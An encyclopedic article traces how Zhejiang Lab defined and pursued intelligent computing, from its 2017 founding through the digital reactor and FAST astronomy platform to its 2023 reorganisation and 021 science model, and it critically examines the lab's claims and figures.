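# Zhejiang Lab's intelligent computing programme and its strategic refocusing

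## How Zhejiang Lab came to define intelligent computing, 2017 to 2023

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is a research institute in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. It opened on 6 September 2017 with a broad remit in networks, AI and information security, and has since made intelligent computing (智能计算) its whole mission. In wider Chinese usage the phrase often means just computing for AI, such as the chips and data centres that train and run models. The lab uses it more broadly, to mean matching each task with suitable computing power and algorithms at the lowest cost. The lab took about five years to settle on that wording.

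### Founders and early directions

The Zhejiang Provincial Government established Zhejiang Lab through *浙江省人民政府关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), a notice dated 21 August. The province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba jointly funded the lab as a research body of mixed ownership, run by a director who answers to a council. The government wanted it to become a national laboratory for network information and chose its research topics with that aim. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) put the province's contribution at 5 billion yuan, about $775 million. Two years later, the lab's recruiters were quoting a figure of 10 billion yuan.

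The 2017 founding order and the lab's own early statements establish that Alibaba was a founder, but later accounts leave it out without explanation. The order names the company, as does Dou (2017), *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab*, a report for the business news service Yicai Global on the day after the opening. The lab also named Alibaba in its notice to students graduating in 2020, *之江实验室 2020校园招聘公告*, and in a job advertisement, Zhejiang Lab (2021). But in July 2023 Yicai Global gave the province as sponsor and the university as co-organiser, and left Alibaba out. A later, undated profile of the lab on a Nature Conferences page credits only the "collective efforts of Zhejiang Province".

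The province's 2017 list gave the lab five initial directions: future network computing and systems, general AI, information security, barrier-free sensing, and smart manufacturing. Intelligent computing was not among them. In 2018, China Daily reported that the lab was opening centres for radar chips and for healthcare data. By autumn 2019, the lab had revised the list to four directions: intelligent perception, intelligent computing, intelligent networks and intelligent systems. AI had become the fifth by July 2021, and later accounts usually repeat this set.

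The lab also changed what it meant by "intelligent computing". In 2019 the term centred on basic AI research and also included new modes of computing and better efficiency. By 2021 AI had become a separate research direction, and intelligent computing covered data science, cognitive science, biological computing, and hardware and software.

On 16 October 2020 the lab launched a batch of large projects under the new name. According to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020), they were meant to remove bottlenecks in computing power, energy efficiency and security. One project was to build a brain-like computer with 10 billion artificial neurons, more than eighty times the 120 million in Darwin Mouse, the lab's existing machine of this kind. Such machines save energy because their units, like nerve cells, stay inactive until a pulse arrives. The other projects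 listed were optical chips, which calculate with light, a "wide-area collaborative" system joining computers in different places, and a large facility for machine perception. None of the four is plainly about security, though Xinhua's list was not complete.

### The 2022 definition

The formal definition came in November 2022, two years after the projects, when Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022) published a paper in the journal *Intelligent Computing* that they called the first comprehensive survey of the subject. The lead author, Zhu Shiqiang, was the lab's first director, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, replaced him in July 2023. Twelve of the 21 authors listed the lab as an affiliation. The rest came from other Chinese institutions and from universities in Vienna, Paris, London, Manitoba, Bielefeld and Strathclyde.

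The first half of their definition calls intelligent computing an area made up of the new theories, architectures and technical capabilities that support a fully connected world, which is too vague to be of much use. The second half is more specific and describes intelligent computing as handling tasks "with the minimum cost according to the specific actual needs", by finding enough computing power, calling the best algorithm and getting the best result.

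A better result usually has a higher cost, so the system usually cannot deliver both the lowest cost and the best result, as the literal wording asks. The reference to actual needs suggests a more sensible reading, though the paper does not state it explicitly. The system should choose the algorithm *a* and hardware *h* that minimise the cost C(*a*, *h*), provided that the quality of the result, Q(*a*, *h*), is at least the level *q* that the user needs. The lowest-cost pair that meets this condition will differ between, for example, a weather service that needs an answer within the hour and a materials scientist who needs one that is right to several decimal places.

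Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that intelligent computing has no generally accepted definition, and they reject two candidates. The first defines it as AI combined with computing technology. They object that this confines the subject to AI, with all of AI's limits, and leaves out the interaction of people, machines and physical things. The three works they cite for this view are general overviews of deep learning, so it is not clear that anyone had proposed it as a definition. The second equates intelligent computing with computational intelligence, an older field that designs algorithms by imitating human or biological intelligence, for example by letting candidate solutions compete and "evolve". They object that the design of the machines and the network of connected devices matter as well as the algorithms.

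Similar terms were already in use. In *数据科学与计算智能*, Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2020) had used 计算智能, which reverses the two words in 智能计算 (intelligent computing), for all present-day AI, because they held that computing power produces it. They chose the English "computing intelligence" to distinguish their term from computational intelligence.

Zhu and colleagues wanted a subject in which intelligence and computing influence each other. "Computing by intelligence" means using intelligent methods to make computers work better, for instance software that interprets a task, splits it up and assigns the parts to machines without a human operator. "Computing for intelligence" means building more powerful and efficient machines so that AI can advance. The two differ more in purpose than in technology, and brain-like computing and processing inside memory chips appear under both.

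They base their case for urgency on demand, writing that the computing power AI requires doubles every 100 days and will grow more than a million times in five years. The two figures do not quite match, because five years of such growth is about 18 doublings, which would multiply demand by roughly 300,000. Their argument still holds, since even that increase would far exceed the improvement of ordinary chips.

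### Vertical and horizontal

The paper describes two ways to find that extra capacity. A vertical architecture consists of machines of one kind and uses intelligent methods to leave less of the hardware idle. A horizontal architecture connects machines of different kinds, often far apart, and shares the work among them.

Their example of the horizontal way is Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold using computers lent by the public. In April 2020, as demand for COVID-19 research rose, 400,000 volunteers joined within three weeks. The network reached 2.5 EFLOPS, or 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second, which was faster than any supercomputer of the time. That averages about 6 trillion operations a second per volunteer, roughly what one good graphics card supplies.

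The Folding@home example supports the argument less than it appears to, because the project's simulations break into pieces that scattered home computers can run separately. In many other scientific problems, each part of the calculation needs constant updates from the others, and a supercomputer with fast internal links would perform far better. Large-scale horizontal computing also existed long before anyone at the lab made it part of a new field. The paper that Zhu and colleagues cite for the 2020 figure dates from 2009, so it cannot contain that figure, and it already reviews eight years of Folding@home's operation.

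The terms also change meaning within the survey. In a later passage on chips, "vertical" means making a single chip faster through better materials and design, and "horizontal" means trying other kinds of chip, such as photonic, quantum or biological ones. The lab's optical and brain-like projects of 2020 are horizontal in this second sense, while its wide-area system is horizontal in the first.

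### Does the definition pick out a field?

Zhu and colleagues distinguished intelligent computing from three established kinds of computing. Supercomputing puts thousands of processors to work on one large problem, and its aim is raw power. Cloud computing rents out machines over the internet, and Zhu and colleagues consider its main concern to be convenience across devices and platforms. Edge computing processes data near its source, such as a factory or a car, so that answers come quickly and less data has to travel. Intelligent computing, Zhu and colleagues write, coordinates storage, communication and calculation across all three according to the task, rather than replacing them or simply adding them together.

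A sceptic could reply that any well-scheduled computing system already does this. The software that runs a supercomputer's queue assigns each job the processors it needs. A cloud service adds machines when traffic rises and switches them off afterwards. For decades, database software has chosen among algorithms for answering a query by estimating which will use the least time and computing resources. All of these systems fit the second half of the definition fairly well, and none had needed a new name.

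*智能计算产业专利导航摘要* (2024), a patent overview on a Zhejiang government website, opens with the lab's definition almost unchanged. It then counts most of the computer industry as intelligent computing, including AI chips, memory chips, optical modules, servers, liquid-cooled racks and cloud platforms. The key companies it lists include the chipmaker SMIC, the server maker Inspur and the internet company NetEase, and IBM, Intel and Hitachi are among the main patent applicants.

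According to the paper, intelligent computing optimises existing resources "systematically and holistically" and should also give rise to new theories and architectures. Of the features the paper lists, automation most clearly distinguishes intelligent computing from other kinds. Unlike a supercomputer's job queue, the ideal system would work out for itself what a task requires, then rearrange both hardware and software to suit it and keep adjusting as the task runs. It would learn from experience and work across machines belonging to different owners who may not trust one another.

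The difference is real but one of degree, and the survey gives no threshold at which an ordinary system becomes an intelligent one. It also acknowledges that much of the theory is missing. It lists matching and scheduling across domains among the unsolved challenges, and states that no solid theory exists for breaking a large system's optimisation problem into small tasks. The definition therefore describes something the lab hoped to build, and it excludes almost nothing if used to mark the boundary of an existing field.

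The paper departs from this definition in its closing discussion, which describes intelligent computing as "the simulation and approximation of human intelligence in machines". That is very close to the second view the paper had rejected at the start. The lab's profile for Nature Conferences instead defines intelligent computing as the convergence of compute-intensive, data-driven and model-based approaches.

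### The fifth paradigm

The lab also made a larger claim, that intelligent computing would change how scientists make discoveries. This claim builds on a scheme by the American computer scientist Jim Gray. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2025), a separate group, summarise the scheme in *科学研究智能化转型* as four successive ways of doing science: experience, theory, computation and data. *Next-Generation Simulation Illuminates Scientific Problems of Organised Complexity* (2024) gives a fuller account. Scientists first observed nature, ran experiments and kept careful records. Theory added principled explanations. Simulation then let researchers run on a computer what they could not easily try in a laboratory, and the fourth paradigm looks for patterns in large bodies of data.

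Zhu and colleagues at the lab argue that a fifth paradigm would add knowledge. In their view, a data-driven model merely executes calculations that humans have specified. It generalises poorly, lacks common sense and cannot explain its results, whereas a person can learn from a few examples. (They were describing the AI of 2022, and much of this criticism no longer applies to later systems.) They propose combining patterns learned from data with deductive reasoning and the known laws of physics, and see this as the prototype of a fifth paradigm. Pan Aimin, chief architect of the lab's "digital reactor", a shared computing platform for scientists, had made a similar point to Zhejiang Daily (2022) in September, saying that intelligent algorithms might bring about a fifth paradigm that combines data with domain knowledge.

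One example in the survey is the simulation of a lithium-silicon alloy. Researchers can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, which is accurate but very slow. A team instead trained a neural network on a set of these calculations and used it to predict the forces, which made the simulation 20 times faster with similar accuracy.

It is doubtful that this amounts to a new paradigm, because it could equally be a faster version of the third, made with tools from the fourth. *Agent4S* (2025) similarly objects that the fifth paradigm had no strict definition and that much of the AI work credited to it only refined the data-driven fourth. It proposes reserving the term "fifth paradigm" for research that AI agents automate, which is a stricter test than the lab's and one that the alloy simulation would fail.

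The idea of a "fifth paradigm" was not exclusive to the lab. *Fifth Paradigm in Science* (Leng, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used the term for a system on the Tianhe-1 supercomputer that searches for catalysts. The system combines numerical simulation and machine learning in a loop, where simulations make up for scarce training data and the learned model replaces some of the simulations. This is closer to a distinct method than anything in the lab's general statements, because one can check whether a project uses this loop.

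### A journal and a standards group

The lab also promoted the term. From May 2022, half a year before the survey, it worked with the journal *Science* to solicit questions about intelligent computing from researchers. It also runs a partner journal, *Intelligent Computing*, in association with the publisher of *Science*. Zhu and colleagues published the final version of their survey there in 2023. Zhu Shiqiang co-edits the journal, so publication in it is weak evidence that specialists elsewhere had accepted the definition.

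Standards could spread the term further, because companies have commercial reasons to follow them. Yicai Global reported that the lab formed the National Standardization Working Group on Intelligent Computing on 30 June 2023. The group covered processing in memory, graph computing (the analysis of networks of linked data), brain-inspired computing, computing with light, scientific computing and an internet of supercomputers. Most of these are particular technologies, which engineers can specify more precisely than "optimal results".

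The group took up the horizontal idea later. Tianyi Cloud's *算力互联互通国标研究组启动大会召开 天翼云“息壤”为产业注入创新活力* (2024) describes the May 2024 launch in Beijing of a study group on connecting computing power across regions, providers and chip architectures. Tianyi Cloud, a state-owned cloud company, was among the study group's first members and used the launch to present Xirang, its platform for making such connections.

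## The digital reactor, 2021 to 2023

When the lab published its definition in November 2022, it had spent a year building a platform on the idea. It announced the "intelligent computing digital reactor" (智能计算数字反应堆) on 30 October 2021, along with its first research projects in materials, crop breeding, drug discovery, astronomy and genomics. The reactor consists of computers and software and has nothing to do with nuclear energy. In *Data reactor meets fusion reactor*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023) explained the name to fusion researchers: data, algorithms, computing power and specialist knowledge go in, computation makes them "react", and research results come out.

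### What the lab launched

The hardware starts with a data centre at the lab's Nanhu headquarters in Hangzhou. Lu (2021), in *之江实验室启动建设智能计算数字反应堆*, a launch report for Guangming Daily, called it one of the largest at any Chinese research institution. The lab planned to combine supercomputers and AI clusters with brain-like machines and computers built for analysing networks, and to add platforms for linking machines in different places. In November 2023, Yang and colleagues mentioned only scientific computing clusters and AI clusters. The other types of machine may still have been connected, but their account doesn't suggest that those machines mattered much.

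Above the hardware, the lab planned a public knowledge base, further knowledge bases for particular fields, and six software services called "engines" for operation management, collaborative computing, knowledge construction, simulation, data processing and human-computer interaction. Lu names the engines but does not explain how they work. A diagram in Zhang's slides on the lab's astronomy work, *天文大数据智能计算与服务平台* (2022), adds tools for building applications and an open interface for outside services. It also lists uses the lab hoped for beyond science, including finance, farming, government services, healthcare and information security.

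Senior scientists praised the project at its launch. Chen Zuoning, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expected it to move research from data-driven to intelligence-driven. Pan Yunhe and Wang Huaimin, both chief scientists at the lab, also spoke well of it. All three were later corresponding authors on the lab's 2022 survey, so their praise is not an outside assessment.

The lab also founded an alliance around the reactor. Its partners included two Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes (the Institute of Computing Technology and the Northeast Institute of Geography and Agroecology), the China National Rice Research Institute and Shanghai University. Lu says that more than 20 leading materials and drug companies were also taking part, but does not name them. The academic partners fit the chosen fields fairly well. Shanghai University, for example, already ran a joint centre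 for computational materials science with the lab.

Four white papers came out with the launch, on breeding, astronomy, drug discovery and materials. Lu names none on genomics, and describes the purpose of the series only as a "deep coupling" of intelligent computing with each field. The lab released a separate, general white paper on 16 November 2021, at a forum it held with the journal *Science*. Chen, Xiao and Xu (2021) report in *直击计算科学最前沿!之江实验室携手Science/AAAS举办智能计算创新论坛* that it covered the origins and forms of intelligent computing, its open problems and the lab's own research. At the forum, Zhu Shiqiang described intelligent computing as using existing resources in the best way and choosing the most suitable method. His wording did not yet include the condition of lowest cost, which makes the 2022 definition more precise.

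The breeding platform, CERESLAB, better illustrates what "coupling" meant in practice. Plant breeders traditionally grow many candidates and keep the best. Zhejiang Daily described a system that instead trains a deep-learning model on genes, molecules, growing conditions and the traits of the resulting plants, and uses it to predict which candidates are worth producing. Breeders would then produce them with gene editing and synthetic biology. The lab was also testing greenhouses built in shipping containers, with sensors that measured the crops and sent the data straight to the reactor. The rice institute and the agroecology institute were already using the platform in September 2022, but both belonged to the alliance, so their use of it is little evidence of wider demand.

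### One job, from request to result

The reactor's operating system, Zhijiang Yaoguang (之江瑶光), connects users to the hardware. Its English name is Alkaid, after the star at the end of the Big Dipper's handle. The lab began building it in October 2021, and version 1.0 was in testing by September 2022.

Yaoguang is meant to solve the problem of incompatibility between computers from different makers. These computers use different designs and instruction sets, so a program written for one may not run on another. Researchers then have to adapt or rewrite their software for each machine they want to use, while other machines stand idle.

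On the astronomy site that Zhang outlined, an astronomer searching a telescope recording for short bursts of radio waves, for example, would find the data, choose a model, adjust its settings and receive a result. Users could start an existing method with one click, or put together a new application for a less common problem with a small amount of code. Yaoguang supplies the parts, and by late 2023 it contained hundreds of ready-packaged frameworks, software modules and applications.

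The operating system must then find somewhere to run the job. A "resource connector" links the clusters, and a scheduler sends the data to particular clusters and machines. A search that uses a neural network would normally go to graphics chips (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, while some simulations run better on general-purpose processors. At the end, the astronomer gets the candidate bursts, with plots for checking them.

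In this example, the user chooses the model and the system chooses the hardware, whereas the definition requires the system to call the best algorithm. Zhejiang Daily calls AI the core of Yaoguang, but says only that the scheduler follows a "policy", without giving the rules or explaining what the AI decides. On this evidence, the reactor of 2022 was a shared computing service with a good software library. Such a service is useful to a scientist who does not want to manage a cluster, but large cloud companies offered something similar.

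The most specific technical goal was to lose less than 10% of computing power when pooling clusters. The newspaper does not define the loss, but the natural reading is that pooled clusters should deliver more than 90% of the total they could deliver separately. For example, two clusters of 100 and 50 PFLOPS would together have to deliver more than 135 PFLOPS.

How hard this target is to meet depends on the job. If a program computes for a time *t* and then waits for a time *w* while the machines exchange data, its efficiency is *t*/(*t* + *w*), so to stay above 90% the wait must be shorter than *t*/9. A burst search can easily meet the target because each stretch of the recording can go to a different machine, and the machines hardly need to communicate. A simulation that exchanges data after every 10 milliseconds of computing must keep each wait below about 1.1 milliseconds. Light in an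 optical fibre travels about 220 km in that time, so clusters in cities farther apart than that could not meet the target on such a job, even with perfect software. The 90% figure was a target in September 2022, and it is hard to interpret without a named job and a measured result.

### The astronomy platform

Astronomy was the lab's main example of what the reactor could do. By July 2022, the lab had a team of 25 working on data from FAST, the Five-hundred-metre Aperture Spherical Telescope in south-west China. The team looked mainly for pulsars, which are spinning dead stars that emit regular pulses, and for fast radio bursts, which are flashes from distant galaxies that last around a thousandth of a second. Only some sources of fast radio bursts are known to repeat.

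Finding a burst takes a lot of computing because thin gas in space delays low radio frequencies more than high ones. The delay between the bottom and top of a telescope's band is roughly

Δ*t* ≈ 4.15 ms × DM × (1/*f*²_low − 1/*f*²_high),

where the frequencies are in gigahertz and DM, the dispersion measure, reflects how many free electrons lie along the way. *Continued radio observations of the persistent radio source associated with FRB20190520B* (2025) gives an average DM of 1,207 for one repeating source. Across the band from 1.05 to 1.45 GHz in which FAST found it, the formula gives a delay of about 2.2 seconds, which is enormous next to a flash of a millisecond. A conventional search does not know the DM in advance, so it corrects the recording for a long list of possible values and looks for a spike each time.

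The lab's platform, FAST@LAB, used deep-learning object detection, a technique best known for finding things such as cars or faces in pictures. On a plot of frequency against time, a delayed burst appears as a curved streak, and a neural network can learn to distinguish it from radio interference.

The amount of data is also a problem. Zhang estimates in the slides that FAST produces about 3 petabytes a month, and proposes keeping only a tenth of it, or about 4 petabytes a year. One slide says the telescope's pulsar survey produces 50 terabytes a day, and another says about 100. Only the higher figure, which amounts to more than 9 gigabits a second, matches the monthly total. Zhejiang Daily reported that FAST data was reaching the reactor in real time. The slides, from two months earlier, still describe real-time searching as a research goal, but both can be true because receiving data is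 easier than searching it.

The lab also built a database of known bursts, which Zhejiang Daily called the only one to offer both frequency-time plots and complete physical measurements. This appears to be Blinkverse, which its makers described in a journal paper in 2023. *Checking the Empirical Relations with the Current Localized Fast Radio Bursts* (2024) lists Blinkverse, at a web address containing Alkaid's name, beside two other catalogues. *Spectro-Polarimetric Properties of CHIME FRB Sources* (2026) cites both the database and a second version that updates the data on the bursts' home galaxies. That citation, three years after the first Blinkverse paper, is better evidence of a lasting contribution than most of the launch publicity.

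### Who found FRB 20190520B?

The lab's largest claim for the platform was that it had helped discover the first persistently active fast radio burst. Zhejiang Daily wrote that in June 2022 the lab's scientists had found the burst and published it in *Nature*, and that FAST@LAB deserved a good share of the credit. The burst is FRB 20190520B, the one with the 2.2-second delay.

The dates rule out most of this. FAST recorded the source on 20 May 2019 during CRAFTS, a survey in which the telescope stays still while the sky drifts past. According to *Simultaneous multi-wavelength observations of the repeating fast radio burst FRB 20190520B* (2024), astronomers found it in the survey's archived data, which contained four bursts. In May 2020 they were already observing it with FAST and the Swift space telescope. The lab started work on Yaoguang 17 months later.

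The work also relied on another telescope, the Very Large Array in the United States. According to *A narrowband burst from FRB 20190520B simultaneously observed by FAST and Parkes* (2025), it located the bursts' home galaxy and confirmed that a steady radio source was physically connected with them. Astronomers had seen such a pairing before, in FRB 20121102A, and it gives theorists a clue to what surrounds the object that produces the bursts.

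The platform therefore had no part in detecting FRB 20190520B or in the observations of 2020. It could have helped with some late analysis, since the paper appeared about seven months after the reactor's launch, but Zhejiang Daily doesn't mention this. Zhang's slides, made by the lab's astronomy team, list the source among six fast radio bursts found by CRAFTS.

The claim that the lab's scientists made the discovery is more likely to rest on shared staff than on the use of the lab's computers. Some astronomers probably worked on both CRAFTS and the lab's team, which would explain why the slides present the survey's finds alongside the team's plans. The credit to the platform may also have come from the lab itself. The Zhejiang Daily article's byline includes Chen Hang, a "correspondent" (通讯员), which is a title Chinese newspapers often use for press staff at the organisation they are covering.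 Chen also co-wrote the report on the lab's forum the previous November.

### How much computing power?

In the launch report, Lu wrote that the reactor could bring together 10 EFLOPS, but spelled this out as 140亿亿 operations a second. Since 亿亿 is 10^16, that is only 1.4 EFLOPS, about a seventh of the stated figure. Zhejiang Daily repeated the 10 EFLOPS figure ten months later and correctly spelled it out as 1000亿亿. The smaller number could have been the lab's own capacity and the larger one a total that included partners' machines, but the discrepancy could just as easily have been a mistake.

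Both articles say that the pooled capacity "can reach" 10 EFLOPS, but neither gives the numerical precision. Qian (2022) reported for China News Service that Hangzhou opened an AI computing centre in May 2022 with 40 PFLOPS in its first phase and plans for 100. The lab's figure is 250 times the capacity of that first phase.

The missing precision matters because a chip's speed can vary greatly with it. Nvidia's datasheet for its servers built on the A100, a chip common in AI clusters of the time, advertises a doubling of speed from switching to 16-bit numbers. The same chips are far slower at the 64-bit precision that many physics simulations need.

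Nvidia gives the A100 chip two peak speeds for 16-bit work. The ordinary rating is 312 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second). The second, 624 TFLOPS, is for "sparse" work, in which two of every four values in a neural network's weights are zero and the chip can skip them. Most programs do not meet this condition. Reaching 10 EFLOPS would take about 32,000 A100s at the ordinary rating or 16,000 at the sparse one, and reaching 1.4 EFLOPS would take about 4,500 or 2,200.

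Neither article gives the number of chips the lab had or distinguishes the lab's machines from those of other institutions. Zhang's slides state only that the reactor supplied EFLOPS-scale computing power. Ownership would matter to scientists using the reactor, because they could rely on other institutions' computers only when those institutions had spare capacity.

Either total would have been ample for the astronomers. According to Zhang's slides, astronomical data processing needs around 100 PFLOPS, which is 1% of 10 EFLOPS and about 7% of 1.4 EFLOPS. That is still more than twice what Hangzhou's new centre offered in its first phase.

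## The narrowing to one mission, 2023 to 2026

The digital reactor was one of more than ten results that Zhejiang Lab presented to the public in September 2022, at its largest such event. Some of the others had little to do with intelligent computing, which the lab made its only mission less than a year later.

### Weak forces, lasers and robots

One exhibit was an instrument for measuring extremely weak forces, which the lab developed with Zhejiang University. It uses light to hold a tiny particle so that even a very slight push can be detected, and it stands on a base 17 metres underground to keep out vibration. Zhejiang Daily gave its resolution as 4.2 × 10^-23 newtons. The gravitational pull between two 70 kg adults on opposite sides of the Earth is about fifty times that force. The instrument's stated sensitivity suggests that a measurement that fine would take about three hours of averaging.

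Another was a machine that writes chip patterns with ten laser beams at once, to a precision of 20 to 50 nanometres. Chipmakers normally project the pattern through masks, which cost about $15 million for a 7-nanometre chip. A machine that needs no masks therefore suits researchers who need only a few experimental chips. The team also developed its own photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, because Japanese companies dominated the supply.

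In November 2022 the lab and the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, invited researchers to apply for grants in eight areas. The 37 topics included picking out one voice in a crowd, legs that keep a two-legged robot steady on sand and gravel, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the proteins that detect smells. Only six topics came under computing for science, covering crops, materials, drugs and gene editing.

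The lab had grown by adding research centres, and by 2023 it had 32. *New Zhejiang Lab research centers to boost AI development* (2018) records that it announced five on one day in September 2018, for robots, machine learning, chips, healthcare data and internet search.

### "One thing"

The provincial government announced Wang Jian's appointment as director on 18 July 2023. According to Yicai Global, the lab had 2,200 employees when he took over, and more than 90% of its research staff had doctorates. Wang had experience building large shared computing systems from Alibaba Cloud, which he set up in 2009 after working as an executive at Microsoft Research Asia. He managed the development of Alibaba Cloud's operating system, Apsara.

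The lab began what it calls its "second founding" (二次创业) in the same month. The fullest account, Jiang Yun's *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”* (2026), a feature in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, relies almost entirely on the lab's own managers and staff. After a discussion among all staff, the lab decided to work only on intelligent computing and to pursue it as "AI + science". It then reappointed its managers, regrouped its staff and redistributed its tasks and resources.

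Wang told Du, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨浙江*, that the lab made this choice because a national research institution has to explore areas where no consensus exists, but that does not mean doing everything. He wanted computing that relies on intelligence and computing that serves it, the same two ideas as in the lab's 2022 survey, so the theory had hardly changed. The "one thing" was also fairly broad, covering satellites, human genomes and the history of the Earth by 2026, so the lab had narrowed its methods more clearly than its subjects.

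### From 32 centres to eight

The managers blamed the lab's main weakness on the PI system, the usual academic arrangement in which each principal investigator controls a team, its projects and its budget. They said the 32 centres kept projects, money and people to themselves, so nobody could move resources between centres or assemble a team big enough for a large task.

The lab replaced the 32 centres with eight and created four mission departments (总体部), for the computing cluster, the data hub, the science model and the satellite constellation. Each department takes on one major task and draws people from several centres. The centres are permanent and maintain the skills and tools the departments need. Li Shunbin, the head of research management, told Jiang Yun that the departments "fight" and the centres "build". The wording echoes China's military reforms of the previous decade, under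 which regional commands direct operations while the army, navy and air force prepare the troops.

Two people run each mission department. The technical chief guides how the task is divided and how its parts fit together. The administrative chief oversees resources and deals with other units and outside partners.

This structure suits work with a clear endpoint, such as building a cluster. It is less obviously suited to research whose goals change as results come in, and a scientist with a good idea outside the four missions probably has a harder time pursuing it than before.

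The lab's favourite evidence for the reform is the constellation, which took 287 days from approval to orbit. Li Chao, its technical chief, told Jiang Yun that this would have been impossible under the PI system. But Zhejiang Daily reported in June 2025 that Li was also deputy director of the lab's space computing centre, and every lab engineer whose unit it gave came from that same centre. Seven outside partners sent teams to Hangzhou to help. The launch shows that the lab could organise a large project quickly, but it is weaker evidence that people now moved freely between centres.

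### Seed classes

The lab needed people who could train large AI models for its new missions, but it had trouble hiring them. Sun Yi, its head of human resources, told Jiang Yun that the best model builders at big technology companies earned 10 million yuan a year. The lab could not outbid those companies or match the prestige of the leading universities and institutes. In March 2024 it started training its own model builders in "seed classes" (种子班). Applicants needed only basic programming ability and some experience using a large model.

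Each class trains a particular model. Members can leave their normal jobs for 45 days to six months to work in groups on parts of the task. The lab provides tutors, data and computing power. The class ends when the task is finished. At first only the lab's staff could join, but companies, universities, research institutes and government ministries later sent people too.

People's Daily's *架AI之桥 解生命密码* (2026) describes the joint team behind the genome model Genos, which came out of one such class. The lab's computer scientists shared offices with biologists from the research institute of BGI, a Chinese genomics company, and the two groups spent the first month learning the basics of each other's subjects. In one discussion of "sequence length", they took a while to notice that the computer scientists meant the number of tokens, the units that a model processes, while the biologists meant the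 number of DNA bases.

By November 2026 the lab had run 35 classes for more than 1,600 people, an average of about 46 per class. The totals are the lab's own, and Jiang Yun does not say how many of the classes produced a model that scientists still use.

### What happened to the rest

Neither Jiang Yun nor Du and colleagues name a field that the lab dropped or say how many staff left or moved. They do not mention the force instrument, the laser machine, the robots, acoustics or cryptography. In 2022 the lab had a centre for quantum sensing, and one of its deputy directors presented the force instrument. News reports from 2025 and 2026 name three centres, for space computing, life-science computing, and earth and space science. Quantum sensing could be among the other five centres, or the work could have moved to Zhejiang University.

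Neither account says whether the lab renamed the digital reactor, absorbed it into something else or shut it down. Absorption seems most likely, because the new structure has a place for each of the reactor's four ingredients. The cluster supplies computing power, the data hub supplies data, the science model replaces many separate algorithms, and the research centres bring specialist knowledge. A photo caption in *우주로 향하는 AI 기술* (2026), a report by Xinhua's Korean service, describes engineers monitoring server clusters through a system called "Zhijiang Cloud". Its job sounds similar to that of the reactor's operating system, Zhijiang Yaoguang, but Xinhua does not connect the two.

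Among the reactor's five original fields, astronomy and genomics have new models, and researchers have used the lab's science model to design materials. The interest in drug discovery continues in part through the Genos team, which hopes to help find drug targets. Crop breeding, the field with the container greenhouses, is absent from these later accounts. Earth science was not one of the original five but has become one of the lab's most prominent fields.

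### The cluster and the data hub

The computing department built a cluster of 10,000 accelerator chips in 203 days, the first at a site called the Zhejiang New Computing Centre. Both figures come only from Jiang Yun, who does not name the chip, give the cluster's speed or say when the 203 days began. If the chips were Nvidia A100s, the cluster would reach about 3 EFLOPS at their ordinary 16-bit rating, less than a third of the 10 EFLOPS that the lab advertised for the reactor in 2022. Newer chips would be several times faster. The reactor's figure was for pooled machines, whereas a single cluster avoids the delays between distant machines, which matters for training a large model.

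The data department runs Haina (海纳), which "connects and gathers" more than 60 petabytes of open data in over 2,000 scientific datasets. This figure also comes from the lab, via Jiang Yun. It is unclear from "connects" how much of the data the lab stores and how much stays with other institutions. At the rate the lab's astronomers estimated in 2022, the FAST telescope alone would produce 60 petabytes in about 20 months. The number of datasets in a form that a model can learn from would therefore be a more useful measure of such a hub than volume alone.

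### The 021 science model

The model department's product is called 021, for "zero to one". It is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and it has 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Wang Jian presented the thinking behind it at a conference in Beijing, and Zhao (2026) wrote up the talk in *科学基础模型不是大语言模型的一个“垂直应用”*.

Wang argues that a language model trained on scientific papers learns only what scientists put into words. In earth science, he said, more than 70% of the key information is in raw observations such as seismic waves and spectra. He wants such data to be a "first-class citizen" in the model, on a par with text. An ordinary language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. 021 is meant to represent text, computer code and scientific data in one numerical space, so that it can pick up links between,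 for example, a spectrum and a molecule. Wang therefore rejects calling 021 a language model adapted to science. He compared scientific data to rice that still needs husking, but Zhao's write-up does not explain the hard part, which is how 021 converts a seismic wave into tokens.

Wang gave one example, in which researchers at the lab used 021 to help design solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. The model's suggestions drew on materials science, physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy, and the team then used it to check the structure and properties of the proposed materials. Wang said that combining disciplines made the design process more efficient, but he gave no figures, and he called the exercise closer to free exploration than to research in the true sense. He did not report that anyone had made one of the materials, and a check by the same model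 that proposed them is weak evidence.

Wang's other example is better, but it may not involve 021, because he did not say which model was used. Sebastian Pios, a researcher at the lab, used an AI model to predict the boiling points of several molecules and got values that conflicted with a 75-year-old reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, went back to the original literature and found that the error was in the database. *Nature* reported the case in August 2026.

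Neither Zhao nor Jiang Yun gives a test score for 021 or compares it with any other model, and no technical paper or outside test appears to be public. Official descriptions of the model also differ. Wang listed its three foundations as knowledge across disciplines, reasoning across fields and understanding across languages. Two months later, Jiang Yun's article gave the third as understanding across types of data.

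Competing Chinese developers had published more. The Chinese Academy of Sciences released ScienceOne 2.0 (磐石) in July 2026. According to Zhao (2026), in *“磐石”1周年*, its developers compared it with two leading general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on more than 60 specialised research tasks and reported that it did much better on most of them. Results from a model's own developers call for some caution, but the comparison does address whether a specialised model is better for research than a general-purpose one. That matters to a scientist choosing a model, because by 2026 general-purpose models were good enough at science that a specialised one needed to show what it added.

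Parameter count alone does not show how well a model performs. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science also released a model that month, called MKB (神珍), with only about 11 billion parameters. Jiang Qingling (2026) reports in *面向科学理解与生成，多模态科学基础模型“神珍”上线* that MKB and Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, each scored higher on ten of 20 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. The academy also published MKB's weights and code, so other researchers can repeat the test.

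### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

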